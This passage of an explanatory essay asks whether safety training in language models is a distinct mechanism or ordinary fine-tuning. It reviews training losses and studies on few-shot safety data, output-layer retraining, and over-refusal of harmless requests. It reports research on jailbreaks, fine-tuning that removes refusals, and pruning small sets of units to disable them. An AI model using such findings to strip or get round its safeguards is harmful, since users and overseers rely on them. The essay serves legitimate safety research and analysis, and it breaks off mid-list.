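# Is safety training a distinct mechanism, or only more fine-tuning on chosen data?

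## What safety training is and what the question asks

Safety training is the part of a language model's training that aims to make the model refuse harmful requests and handle sensitive ones carefully. Developers do it late, after the model has learned language and most of what it knows. A model that follows instructions but has had no safety training will explain how to embezzle money about as readily as it answers a harmless question. After safety training, the model should refuse to explain this but still help an accountant who wants to spot embezzlement.

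Researchers disagree about whether safety training is more than ordinary fine-tuning. Some say it adjusts the same weights in the same way as teaching a model to translate or summarise, only with examples chosen for safety. Others argue that the training method, the structure that forms inside the network, or the teaching of reasons makes it something more. The answer affects how far anyone can rely on a model's learned refusals.

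### Next-token prediction and the base model

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After "so long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a high probability and "of" a very low one. To produce text, software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again. It produces refusals the same way as any other answer.

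The probabilities come from a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. Pretraining sets them. The network predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and an algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta repeated this over more than 15 trillion tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, contrasts this method with conventional software, since programmers write no rules about the content into the network.

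Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Lambert (2026), in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since the prompt could plausibly come from a list of questions. It likewise continues a harmful request with whatever might follow in a document, which could be instructions, a scolding or another question.

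### Fine-tuning as the same adjustment on chosen data

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model's weights on a smaller, chosen set of data. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example pairs a prompt with an answer that the model should imitate. Training lowers a quantity called the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

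Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the example answer, and $y_{<t}$ are the answer's tokens before position $t$. The model's weights are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with those weights assigns to the right token at position $t$. The negative logarithm turns this probability into a penalty, which is zero when the probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

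Pretraining minimises the same sum over running text. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the collection of prompts and answers as simply additional training data. Lambert lists a few practical details that change. Developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to produce answers and not questions. They also use smaller batches and steps. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the peak step size was 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT.

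Safety examples can enter this process as ordinary data. In one case Jurafsky and Martin describe, researchers took harmful questions from existing collections, had a language model paraphrase them and write safe replies, checked the replies by hand, and mixed the results into a general instruction dataset.

Suppose one such example asks how to embezzle money, and its answer begins "I can't help with that". Before training, the model gives the first token, "I", a probability of 0.05, which adds $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$ to the loss. After training, the probability is 0.9 and the token adds only $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.1$. Another example asks how long to boil an egg, and its answer begins "About seven minutes". If the probability of "About" also rises from 0.05 to 0.9, its contribution to the loss falls by the same amount. The sum has no term for whether an answer concerns safety. The initial correction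 is also the same size in both cases, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's raw score for the right token is the token's probability minus one, or −0.95.

The training algorithm works backwards from the raw score and distributes the correction over the weights. The distribution depends on the activations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input. A question about embezzlement and a question about eggs produce different activations, so their corrections change the weights differently. We therefore can't infer from equal losses what forms inside the network. But equal losses do show that in SFT the safety content is in the examples, which is the starting point for the claim that safety needs only chosen data.

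### Preference pairs and scores

SFT shows the model only what to imitate, while preference optimisation also shows it what to avoid. Each preference example contains a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model preferred. Jurafsky and Martin give a safety example in which the preferred answer calls embezzlement a felony and declines to help, while the rejected one begins by suggesting fake expense reports.

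A widely used loss for such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For one pair it reads:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The probability of a whole answer, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the product of its token probabilities. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the model after SFT, so $\Delta(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much an answer's probability has risen or fallen since then. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger value of the positive constant $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference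 during training.

At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so both values of $\Delta$ are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the refusal by 5 and lowers that of the fake expense reports by 5, the difference between the two values of $\Delta$ is 10, $\beta$ scales it to 1, and the loss drops to about 0.31. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the refusal had fallen by 2 and that of the harmful answer by 12, because DPO scores only the gap, whereas SFT would have penalised the fall in the refusal's probability.

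So the two losses can push a model in different directions, although both are computed from the log-probabilities of answers. The log-probability of an answer is its SFT loss with the sign reversed. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, write three safety methods, SFT, DPO and unlearning, in terms of this quantity. Unlearning directly rewards a preferred answer and penalises an unwanted one. Like SFT, DPO uses the same calculation whatever the topic, so a pair of egg recipes, one clear and one rambling, is handled in the same way as the embezzlement pair.

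In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers to a prompt, a scorer grades each one, and the algorithm makes the tokens of well-graded answers more probable and those of badly graded answers less probable. The scorer may be a reward model (a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer), a language model with written instructions, or, in mathematics, a program that checks the result. RL usually also penalizes drift from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this same objective of high reward with little drift. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. Actual training only approximates this. Unlike DPO, which works from a fixed set of pairs, RL keeps drawing new answers from the model as it changes.

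In RL, the prompts and the score are the parts specific to safety. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), for example, the reward on harmless prompts is the average of two grades, one from a reward model that favours helpful answers and one from a language-model judge that discourages refusals. The same update rule would train arithmetic if the scorer checked arithmetic instead.

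Accounts differ on where safety comes in the training order. Jain and colleagues count three stages, with safety fine-tuning as the last. Jurafsky and Martin count four (pretraining, instruction tuning, preference alignment, and RL on problems with checkable answers), and safety examples can appear in more than one of them. Lambert reports that leading models go through many rounds of post-training. So "the safety phase" is a convenient name for examples and scores that a developer may have spread over several stages.

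### Four meanings of "distinct mechanism"

People who ask whether safety training is a distinct mechanism may have any of four things in mind.

Safety training could be distinct in its procedure if it changed the weights by a rule that other training does not use. Safety training by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) plainly does not. Reinforcement learning (RL) does differ from SFT, but developers also use RL to train mathematics and tone, so this difference does not by itself set safety training apart. It would if dependable refusals turned out to need a particular method that other skills do not.

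"Mechanism" can mean a separate structure inside the network. Safety training might create a part that responds to harmful requests and triggers refusals, and that researchers could locate and switch off while the rest kept working. Jain and colleagues use the word in this sense when they ask what "safety mechanism" a model learns from safety fine-tuning. The models they study were trained with the losses above, so a separate structure would not require a special training procedure.

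*Different behaviour.* Refusals might carry over to new inputs better or worse than other trained skills do, or fade faster under later training. To tell whether refusals are special, one would have to compare them with other trained behaviours, such as translation or a habit of answering in bullet points, that had a similar amount of original training and then went through the same further training. A model that stops refusing after further training might lose those behaviours just as quickly.

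*A separate component outside the model.* The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with other software. That software can include a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, separate safeguards that developers build in through training from those they add at deployment. A filter is distinct from the model's own refusals, even when the filter is itself a trained network. But users often cannot tell whether the filter or the model refused a request, and evidence about a whole product can easily be mistaken for evidence about training.

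The answer may depend on which meaning of "distinct" is used. Plain SFT could produce a compact refusal circuit, which would make safety training ordinary in procedure but distinct in structure. An elaborate RL method could also spread its effects so thinly through the model that no separate part exists. Refusals could even behave unusually for an ordinary reason, such as training on a small number of examples that nearly all open with the same few words. Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from using evidence about one meaning to answer the question in another.

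### Measuring refusals

The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. Many of these requests are jailbreaks, worded to get a safety-trained model to answer what it would normally refuse. A judge, either a person or another model, decides whether each answer counts as harmful.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates support a conclusion about safety only if they estimate comparable things and measure them validly. For example, the rate reported for the same model can change with the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of getting the model to comply. An evaluator who tries each request once will report a rate of about 10%. An evaluator who tries each request ten times and counts a success if any attempt works will report about 65%,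 provided the attempts are independent.

Refusing and being harmless are also separate properties, so *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) labels refusal and harm separately. An answer may not refuse and still not comply, as when a base model responds to a harmful question with another question.

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. The second measure is therefore over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an everyday programming question. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a standard test, with 250 safe prompts of ten types that a well-calibrated model should answer and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Counting only whether a model refused misses differences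 between responses. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* includes a five-step scale that runs from a direct answer, through a partial answer that offers a safe alternative, to a shutdown that lectures the user and refuses even safe neighbouring requests. A partial answer may be a careful way to handle a sensitive question, yet a crude judge could mark it down as a refusal.

### Two kinds of robustness

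When people call safety training "brittle", they may mean that it fails on unfamiliar requests or that later training undoes it. The first failure occurs when the prompt $x$ changes while the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. The second results from a change in $\theta$ and can occur even on prompts the model used to refuse.

Unfamiliar requests are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the examples used in safety training. They include jailbreaks, but also requests that are unfamiliar for innocent reasons, such as being in a language the safety examples did not cover. Later training may be hostile, as when somebody fine-tunes a model on harmful answers to remove its refusals. It may also be benign fine-tuning, which uses harmless data and is not intended to change safety behaviour, as when a company adapts a model to its customer-service records.

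Testing robustness to different prompts requires less access than testing robustness to later training. Anyone with a chat window can vary the prompt, but changing the weights requires a downloaded model or a fine-tuning service. Chouldechova and colleagues leave attacks that change the weights out of their analysis because they need a different setup from prompting. One kind of robustness also does not guarantee the other. A model might refuse harmful requests in every language but stop after an afternoon of fine-tuning, or keep refusing in English through a year of updates without ever having refused in Zulu. Even a low attack success rate applies only to the weights tested, so to find out whether refusals survive later training, an evaluator has to put the same requests to the model before and after that training, with the same judge and the same number of attempts.

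## The case that safety training is only fine-tuning on chosen data

A training loss is computed the same way whether or not an example is about safety. Researchers who see safety training as ordinary fine-tuning also claim that pretraining already gives a model what it needs to refuse well, including the ability to recognise harmful requests, and that a little ordinary training brings the behaviour out. If they are right, a safe model and an unsafe one differ because of the examples their developers chose. They would be wrong if refusals took far more training than other behaviours, or if good refusals required some special method whatever the examples.

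### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The claim grew out of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed for assistants in general in *LIMA* (2023). "Alignment" here means all the training that turns a base model into a helpful and harmless assistant, so it includes safety training. The hypothesis is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it only "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model might continue a question in many ways, and alignment trains it to answer.

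If alignment mostly selects a format, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-weight LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. They used only SFT, without preference optimisation or RL. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated the resulting model, LIMA, equal to or better than GPT-4 in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained by RL on human feedback, in 65%.

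Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was unstated.

The hypothesis doesn't fit refusals perfectly. A refusal has a format, as a numbered list does, but a model has to judge what the user wants before it can decide whether to refuse. The hypothesis covers refusals only if pretraining also supplies this judgement.

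### What "a program of a few kilobytes" means

Words such as "knowledge" and "format" were vague enough that supporters and critics could talk past each other. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a length in bits. They define a task $T$ by a set of possible inputs, a probability distribution over those inputs, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task, for someone who already has a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen performance $\delta$:

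$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that may use the model, and we measure its average score over inputs from the task's distribution. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

A program in this sense is a Python script plus any data, extra weights or prompt text it includes. Its length doesn't count the pretrained model or standard software libraries. One kind of program contains a compressed set of training examples, which it unpacks and uses to fine-tune the model before answering the test questions. Other programs include a small add-on set of weights, or a prompt with a few worked examples, and leave the model's own weights unchanged.

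The programs can be so short because the model does the compressing. A token the model gives probability $q$ takes about $-\log_2 q$ bits to store, which is the SFT loss for that token in different units. The "I" that opens a refusal takes 4.3 bits if the model gives it a probability of 0.05, and 0.15 bits at 0.9. Text to which the model already assigns high probability takes almost no space, so a program's length reflects what the examples add to the model's existing predictions.

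Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a program of 4,358 bits brought the open model Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, a grade-school maths test. The three base models they studied scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. Another program, of 3,992 bits, raised Olmo 3 7B's score for English-to-French translation from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations. Each program is about half a kilobyte, while a page or two of plain, uncompressed text takes up a few kilobytes.

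The best scores require much longer programs. The Olmo 3 7B base model needed about 5 million bits to reach its highest maths score, and a smaller model, SmolLM3, needed 6.2 gigabytes. Earlier critics of the hypothesis had similarly argued that performance on many tasks keeps rising with more fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer them by including the target performance in the definition, so that a short program can reach a good score without reaching the best one. This is a fair reply, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because they decline to say what length would be too long. The lengths they report are also upper bounds, since a shorter program may always exist.

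They measured maths, translation and instruction following, but not refusals. Their work offers a standard for judging safety training, but the evidence about safety has to come from other studies.

### A few hundred safety examples

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured how many safety examples a model needs. They took 20,000 general instructions and answers from the public Alpaca collection and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. They made the safety examples with the recipe that Jurafsky and Martin describe, using GPT-3.5 to turn harmful questions into instructions and write the safe replies. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and another open model, Falcon 7B, on the mixtures.

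Bianchi and colleagues found that LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned without safety examples, gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Harm scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. The paper summarises this amount as 3% of the training data. General ability barely changed, with accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, at 77.16% with no safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000.

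This allows a rough estimate of program length. If 500 safety examples averaged 80 tokens each, at 1.5 bits per token, they would take 60,000 bits, or 7.5 kilobytes, to store. The token count and the bits per token are assumptions, and the program would also need the general instructions. But the safety part of the data seems about as small as the hypothesis predicts.

The models' behaviour also reflected the content of the examples. Trained with 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave over-cautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few such prompts. They also examined MPT-7b-chat, whose training mixture included an older safety dataset in which the assistant often dodges questions instead of declining them. This model often responded to malicious instructions by saying it did not understand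 the question, a common reply in that dataset.

Even the model trained without safety examples tended to reject a hateful claim when the prompt asked whether it agreed, but it wrote in support of the claim when told to. The model evidently had some grasp of what was objectionable, possibly from pretraining, but did not use it to decide whether to comply.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested this more directly by fine-tuning base models on answers with the requests removed, so the models never saw a harmful request during this training. They mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals into sets of 1,000 ordinary answers. The models still refused harmful test requests at rates close to those of models trained on requests paired with answers, although they needed more refusals in their training data to reach those rates. Both groups refused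 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones about equally often.

The refusals did contain information about the missing requests, because each explained what was being declined. A reply that mentions breaking into someone's house, for example, reveals a good deal about the request. Still, the model had to connect such replies to new requests by itself, and it can only have learned how to do that in pretraining.

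### Retraining only the output layer

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) noted a weakness in much of the earlier work, which inferred that alignment is superficial from evidence that simple methods can imitate it. They wanted to measure how much of an aligned model's behaviour a deliberately shallow change could reproduce.

A language model processes its input through many inner layers, which end in a list of activations. A final output layer turns these activations into one raw score per token in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues kept the base model's inner layers fixed and trained only a correction to the output layer:

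$$\hat{l}_t = (W_b + \Delta W_b)\, f_b(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the text so far, $f_b$ is the fixed inner layers, $W_b$ is the original output matrix, $\Delta W_b$ is the correction, and $\hat{l}_t$ is the resulting list of raw scores for the next token. To train the correction, they fed the same text to the aligned model and adjusted $\Delta W_b$ to bring the two models' next-token probabilities together. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they move apart. The correction can change which tokens the model makes likely given the inner layers' output, but not how those layers combine information from the text.

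They compared this version with the base model, with Meta's own aligned version (Llama 2 Chat), and with two other cheap methods. One was URIAL, a fixed prompt that shows the base model a few sample exchanges, including a refusal, and changes no weights. The other was fine-tuning in the style of LIMA. The harm rate is the share of 100 requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, on which a GPT judge gave the answer the worst of five grades. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

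| Version | Harm rate | Maths accuracy | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Aligned model | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Base model with retrained output layer | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Base model with URIAL prompt | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| LIMA-style model | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

On harm, the retrained output layer matched the aligned model, but in maths it recovered only about half of the improvement. One worked example helps explain the difference. Asked for the total cost of some pastries, the base model added up three unit prices and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it worked step by step, as the aligned model did, and found the right cost for each item. It then added 204, 160 and 330 and got 894, while the aligned model got the correct total, 694. The new output layer had reproduced the layout of the aligned model's solution,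 but not its reliability in carrying out the steps.

The results for Llama 2 13B were similar. The harm rate fell from 0.80 to 0.00, and maths accuracy reached 0.23, compared with 0.32 for the aligned model. For Mistral 7B, an open model from another developer, the harm rate fell from 0.92 to 0.12, compared with 0.06 for the aligned version.

Chen and colleagues also made a portable version of the correction, which works from the base model's highest raw scores instead of its inner activations. They trained it on the 7B model and attached it to the 13B model, whose harm rate also fell to 0.00. In another test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on a small dataset that destroys its refusals, which raised the harm rate from 0.00 to 0.96. Attaching the correction lowered it to 0.08, with almost no loss of general knowledge.

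These results suggest, but don't prove, that the base model's inner layers already separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so that safety training only has to connect this information to the right words. The 421 harmful requests used for training and the 100 used for testing all came from AdvBench, and none of the four benchmarks measured over-refusal. A correction triggered by the general style of AdvBench requests, regardless of harm, could have scored just as well.

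A shallow change can still be large. The output layer of Llama 2 7B holds about 131 million numbers, which take up far more than a few kilobytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the method on maths with Olmo 3 7B, but it produced neither short programs nor high accuracy. They see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a single layer can extract. Their objection weakens the conclusion that maths needs deep changes, but not the finding that a model can be made to refuse AdvBench prompts without them.

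### How much the choice of examples decides

The LIMA-style model had a higher harm rate than its base model. It had learned to answer questions helpfully from a dataset with 13 safety examples in 1,000, and it probably answered harmful requests helpfully too. A base model often fails to produce a usable answer, which keeps its harm rate down for reasons unrelated to safety.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning does not make a model safe unless the examples teach it to be safe. The increase is less dependable. For Llama 2 13B the rate rose only from 0.80 to 0.82, and for two models the LIMA-style version had a lower rate than the base model (0.68 against 0.92 for Mistral, and 0.17 against 0.29 for Qwen). The retrained output layer also differed from the LIMA-style model in two ways at once, because it learned from different examples and it learned by copying another model's full probabilities,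 not just its text.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion weights on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. They kept the harmful requests and training settings the same and changed only how the refusals were written. Some refusals opened with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gave a reason, while others gave only the reason.

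Llama 3.1 8B complied with 2% of AdvBench requests whether its training answers contained the stock phrase or gave only reasons. But it helped with only 39% of the harmless lookalikes in the XSTest benchmark when the answers contained the stock phrase, compared with 71% when they gave only reasons. When the reasons also named the specific act, such as counterfeiting money, the figure rose to 80%, and compliance on AdvBench was 4%. Changing the wording of 256 answers roughly doubled the share of harmless requests the model helped with, which is a strong reason to look at the data first.

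### Refusal as a yes-or-no decision

Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, adapt the older hypothesis to refusals. They reason that a model able to carry out a malicious request must already have the knowledge to do so, so safety training only has to teach it whether to fulfil or refuse a request, and a few ways to refuse. They treat the choice between fulfilling and refusing as an implicit yes-or-no classification, and infer that such a simple task should depend on few parts of the network.

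As a first check, Li and Kim compared activations in models with and without safety training. They gave each model a malicious question alone, then the same question followed by the opening words of either a refusal or a compliant answer. Activations for the question alone were closer to those for the refusal version in models with safety training, and closer to those for the compliant version in models without it. Li and Kim call this evidence "necessary but not enough", because safety training may also make changes that the measurement misses.

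The models differed in the early layers as well as the late ones. Retraining the last layer may be enough to reproduce refusals on a benchmark, but the safety training developers use seems to change much earlier layers too.

Li and Kim then looked for the units (neurons and channels) on which refusals depend. They scored every unit twice, once on harmful requests and once on general tasks. A unit scored highly if its activation varied a lot across inputs and its outgoing weights were large. They then removed the units that mattered most for safety relative to general tasks. In Llama 2 7B Chat, removing 1.3% of units raised the attack success rate from 18% to 84% when the model ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before the user's message). Average accuracy on general tasks fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, removing 1.4% of units raised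 the attack success rate from 29% to 93%.

The freezing experiment tested whether holding some units fixed while fine-tuning the same two models on harmless instructions would preserve refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca raised its rate of highly harmful answers from 0.3% to 16.1%. Freezing the safety-critical units and the top 6% of "complex" units, which serve both safety and general tasks, limited the rate to 7.2%. Freezing all the complex units limited it to 4.5%, but they make up about 70% of this model, so less than a third of its units were left free to change. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on another harmless dataset, the rate rose from 3% to 37.2% without freezing and still reached 23.6% with all the complex units frozen.

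Freezing so much of a network might preserve refusals just by limiting change of any kind. Li and Kim address this possibility with a comparison to LoRA, which leaves all the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. With LoRA, the rate on the Alpaca test rose to 25.2%, higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. So it seems to matter which units stay fixed, not only how many.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts Li and Kim's work as further support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. That reading is right about procedure, because nothing in their account requires a special way of changing weights. But they also set out to separate safety from the rest of alignment, and they describe a small group of units that refusals depend on. A distinct safety structure might look like this, so their work also gives the opposing view some support.

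How strongly these units count against the fine-tuning view depends on whether training built them for safety or reused existing ones. Removing a unit can show that refusals need it, but not that training built it for that purpose. Li and Kim write that safety is "relying on (not constructed by)" these units. When they compared Llama 2 before and after alignment, many units that had served only general tasks had also taken on a role in safety, which looks more like reuse. They didn't run the same removal test on another trained habit, such as answering in bullet points. If that habit also rested on about 1% of the units, the concentration would be a normal result of fine-tuning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, says that localised components are consistent with some refusal behaviour being modular, but don't show that safety as a whole is an added filter.

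### Cheap to install is not the same as robust

There is a strong case that a few hundred ordinary examples can make a small model refuse plainly harmful requests, but the case that all safety training works this way is weaker.

Most of the safety results come from models with 7 to 13 billion weights, many of them from 2023. Bianchi and colleagues say they don't know whether the number of examples needed stays the same as models grow. The evidence is also less varied than the number of studies suggests, because An and colleagues and Kim and Kim both took their refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset.

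The small amounts of data also understate how much training these results required. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained to refuse, wrote the safe replies in that dataset. Chen and colleagues trained their output layer to copy Llama 2 Chat, which had been through Meta's full safety training. These experiments show that refusals are easy to pass on once some model has learned them. Defenders of the data view can correctly reply that good examples are still just examples, wherever they come from, but this leaves open whether anyone could have written equally good ones without a more elaborate method at an earlier stage.

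The biggest gap is in which requests were tested. In the task-complexity definition, a task includes a distribution over inputs and a target score. Refusing 95% of blunt requests in English is therefore a different task from refusing 99.9% of requests from people trying to get around the refusals. We can't infer the length of a program for the second from a short program for the first. Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests and expected skilled attackers to get past their models. Even switching from questions to instructions made a difference. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied more often with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") than models trained on instructions did.

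Kim and Kim measured a larger gap between direct and jailbreak-style requests. Their Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B models complied with no more than 6% of the direct requests in AdvBench, but with an average of 15% to 27% of requests across four jailbreak-style benchmarks, depending on the model and the wording of the training answers. If safety training is only fine-tuning on chosen data, more or better examples should close this gap without changing the training method.

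## The case that the training method matters as well as the data

Some researchers think that what a model learns about refusing harmful requests depends on the training method as well as the examples. Suppose two copies of a model train on the same harmful requests. One learns to imitate refusals that someone else wrote, while the other generates its own answers and gets a score for each. These researchers expect the two models to respond differently to jailbreaks that neither has seen, and they think better examples will not always make up for a poor method. Their view would be much weaker if different methods produced much the same refusals from the same data.

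### From a score to a change in the weights

Reinforcement learning (RL) tries to raise the average score $r(x,y)$ of the model's own answers $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The sum runs over every possible answer. To find out how to change the weights, we take the gradient $\nabla_\theta$, the list of derivatives with respect to each weight. The score of a given answer doesn't depend on the weights, so only the probability changes:

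$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can add up all possible answers. But the chain rule says that $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$, so we can replace $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ with $\pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

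The last expression is an average over answers drawn from the model, so software can estimate it from a few of those answers. Lambert derives the same result for longer sequences of actions.

Moving the weights along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes the answer $y$ more probable. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would move them in the same direction if $y$ were an example to imitate, because its loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. RL multiplies that direction by the answer's score.

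Suppose a model asked for help with embezzlement refuses with probability 0.2 and otherwise gives a harmful answer. A refusal scores 1 and a harmful answer scores 0. In ten attempts, the model typically refuses twice. The eight harmful answers add nothing to the update because they score 0, and each refusal adds exactly what it would as an SFT example. The update is therefore the same as fine-tuning on the model's own two refusals, except that the step is one fifth as large because it is averaged over ten attempts instead of two.

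When answers are scored 0 or 1, a single RL update does the same thing as rejection sampling, in which a developer has the model generate answers, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes on the rest. This supports the view that safety training is only more fine-tuning on chosen data.

### What imitation leaves out

Scores can also be negative, in which case the update makes the answer less probable. SFT has no term that does this directly. If the model gave ten harmful answers in a row, scores of 0 would leave it unchanged, but scores of −1 would make all ten less probable.

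However, training with negative scores is closer to imitation than it seems. In the example, a small increase in the refusal's raw score changes the log-probability of a refusal by 0.8 times that increase, and the log-probability of the harmful answer by −0.2 times. With scores of 1 and 0, the expected push towards refusal is 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.16. With scores of 0 and −1, it is 0.8 × (−1) × (−0.2), which is also 0.16. As Lambert explains, subtracting the same number from every score leaves the expected gradient unchanged and affects only how noisy the estimate is. This holds only while the model keeps generating new answers, because with a fixed set of answers, pushing some of them down does change the result.

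The source of the answers matters more. SFT trains the model to predict each token of a good answer from the good tokens before it. In use, though, the model continues from its own tokens, and if it has started with "Sure, here is how", it may be in a position that no training example covered. RL trains on answers the model generates, so the data reflect its current mistakes. As long as the model produces such openings, RL includes them and scores what follows.

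Lambert describes the difference using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions, whose value depends on the order of the two distributions. SFT minimises $\text{KL}(\pi_\star \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, where $\pi_\star$ is the distribution of example answers. This averages over the examples and penalises the model for giving any of them a low probability. RL with a penalty for drifting from the starting model minimises $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\star)$, where $\pi_\star$ is now the starting model reweighted towards answers with high scores. This averages over the trained model's own answers and penalises it for producing ones that the reweighted model would rarely give.

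Lambert also describes a navigation experiment in which Chu and colleagues trained a model to follow a route using compass directions, then tested it with left and right. RL raised its accuracy per step on the test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%. RL may not have the same advantage in preparing a model to refuse unfamiliar requests, because a program can check each move in a navigation task, whereas the scorer in safety training is often another model, which makes mistakes.

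### Imitation, written reasoning and preference pairs

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three methods that use fixed data. They wanted to know whether the method changes how refusal works inside a model as well as how often the model refuses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways:

- SFT on 16,000 harmless prompts from the Alpaca collection and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.
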